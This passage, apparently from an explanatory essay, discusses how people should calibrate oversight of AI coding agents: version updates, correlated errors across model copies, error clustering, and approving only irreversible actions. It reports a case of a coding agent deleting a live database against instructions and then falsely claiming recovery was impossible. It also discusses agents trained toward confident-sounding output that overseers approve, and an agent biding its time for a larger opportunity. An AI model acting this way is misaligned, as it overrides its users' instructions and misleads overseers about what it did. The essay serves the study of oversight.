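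Users don't seem to treat a new model version as a new start. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. It also means that users didn't visibly pull back when a new version arrived, as a principal would if she thought the agent's record had to start again. This may have been reasonable, since users probably expected each version to be better than the last.

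Even a modest doubt about a new version can justify checking it. For the agent who is either careful or careless, with a loss of $10,000 per failure, checks stop being worthwhile after 74 clean tasks. After 100 clean tasks, the principal has stopped checking. Then an update arrives, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it has changed the agent enough to make the old record irrelevant. Her estimate of the chance that the agent is careless rises from 0.6% to 15%, so she should check the next 41 tasks.

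Models from the same company can differ in how much they reduce their checks of a reliable teammate. In Chen's game, GPT-5.1 cut its checks by 85%, while GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model with a higher version number, cut them by about 40%.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have an advantage over human agents because one copy's record is evidence about the others. If 1,000 users each see 100 clean tasks from the same version, they have 100,000 between them, and by the rule of three its failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, compared with below 3% from a single user's tasks. This works if the users give the agent similar tasks and notice its failures, but participants in the experiment on silent defects missed most of the defects.

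Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other because they are so alike. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39% of respondents used another tool or agent to review an agent's work. Suppose an agent introduces a defect in 2% of tasks and the reviewer catches 90% of the defects it can see. If the two make mistakes independently, 0.2% of tasks end up with a hidden defect. If half of the defects come from a misreading that both share, so that the reviewer can't see them, the figure is 1.1%. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even programs written separately by different people failed together, and copies of one model are presumably even less independent.

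Errors may also cluster in time. For example, an agent that misunderstands a failed test may edit the wrong file and be misled further by the result. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether past errors help predict new ones in logs from coding agents and from agents working under conflicting goals. In both datasets, a statistical model that included past errors predicted new ones better than a model that did not. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because they had labelled some of the errors provisionally and had tried other specifications first. If the result holds, one failure is a stronger reason to resume checking than the one-period rule implies, at least for a while.

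### What an AI agent has to lose

Unlike Diamond's borrower, an AI agent may have no continuation value to protect, but its developer does, since customers may leave after a bad failure. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. The developer can protect its continuation value only by training and testing the agent, and even a developer with a great deal to lose may ship an agent with faults it hasn't found.

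Training can create a different incentive. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success and train on it. A tired overseer approves whatever is easy to skim and sounds sure, so the next version may produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans. The agent would then resemble the start-up that buys good-looking results for its investors, though not necessarily because anyone intended it. Mitchell and colleagues predict this effect but don't measure it. An agent deliberately waiting for a larger opportunity would get the same approvals.

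### Taking control back and handing it over again

Yan and colleagues use the clustering of errors to work out when a person should take over from an agent and when she should hand the work back. In their model, the rate of incidents has a fixed baseline μ, and each incident raises it for a time. After a single incident t hours ago, a simple version of the rate is

μ + a × 2^(−t/h)

where a is the initial rise and h is the time it takes to fall by half. Suppose μ is 1% an hour, a is 9% and h is two hours. If human control costs an extra $20 an hour and prevents incidents that cost $1,000 each, it is worthwhile while the rate is above 2%. The person should therefore keep control for a little over six hours after an incident and then hand back. If an incident costs $10,000, the threshold is 0.2%, which is below the baseline, and she should never hand over at all.

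Once the effect of an incident has faded, the rate is 1% whether the agent has been clean for a day or a year. In this model, unlike Diamond's, a long clean record doesn't give the agent more freedom, because the baseline is known and nobody learns anything about the agent's type.

Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these decisions in a simulation. When the AI agent began in control, the program gave the person control 46% of the time in the standard case. This fell to 0.9% when incidents triggered others half as strongly, and rose to 74% when they did so one and a half times as strongly. The program was just as sensitive to the price of human labour. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard level cut the person's share from 76% to 14%.

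The model assumes that the supervisor sees each incident promptly, but the evidence on silent defects suggests that she often won't. She may not be able to rely on the agent to report incidents either. Yan and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Their model also holds the severity of incidents fixed, so failures in a cluster are more frequent but no more severe. It excludes emergencies that need an immediate stop.

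Under *graduated autonomy*, a company approves every action of a new agent and relaxes the requirement as the agent proves reliable. The company should judge reliability separately for each kind of action. If an agent has made 300 clean file edits, the company can be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% of edits wrong, but it has learned almost nothing about how the agent handles deletions. An edit counts as clean only if nobody had to correct it, and a new version of the model should keep only part of the credit the old version earned.

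Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve each action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and Chen makes a similar argument based on the models that checked too much to act. But replacing approvals with standing rules can also reduce protection. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People who approved actions one at a time let through most of those that overstepped the agent's task, but rules that users wrote in advance blocked even fewer.

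A company could instead relax approval only for actions it can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions taken by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Someone who approved just those would review one action in 125 and could read each one properly. Claude judged each action separately, though, so the estimate doesn't cover harm that builds up over a series of steps that each look reversible.
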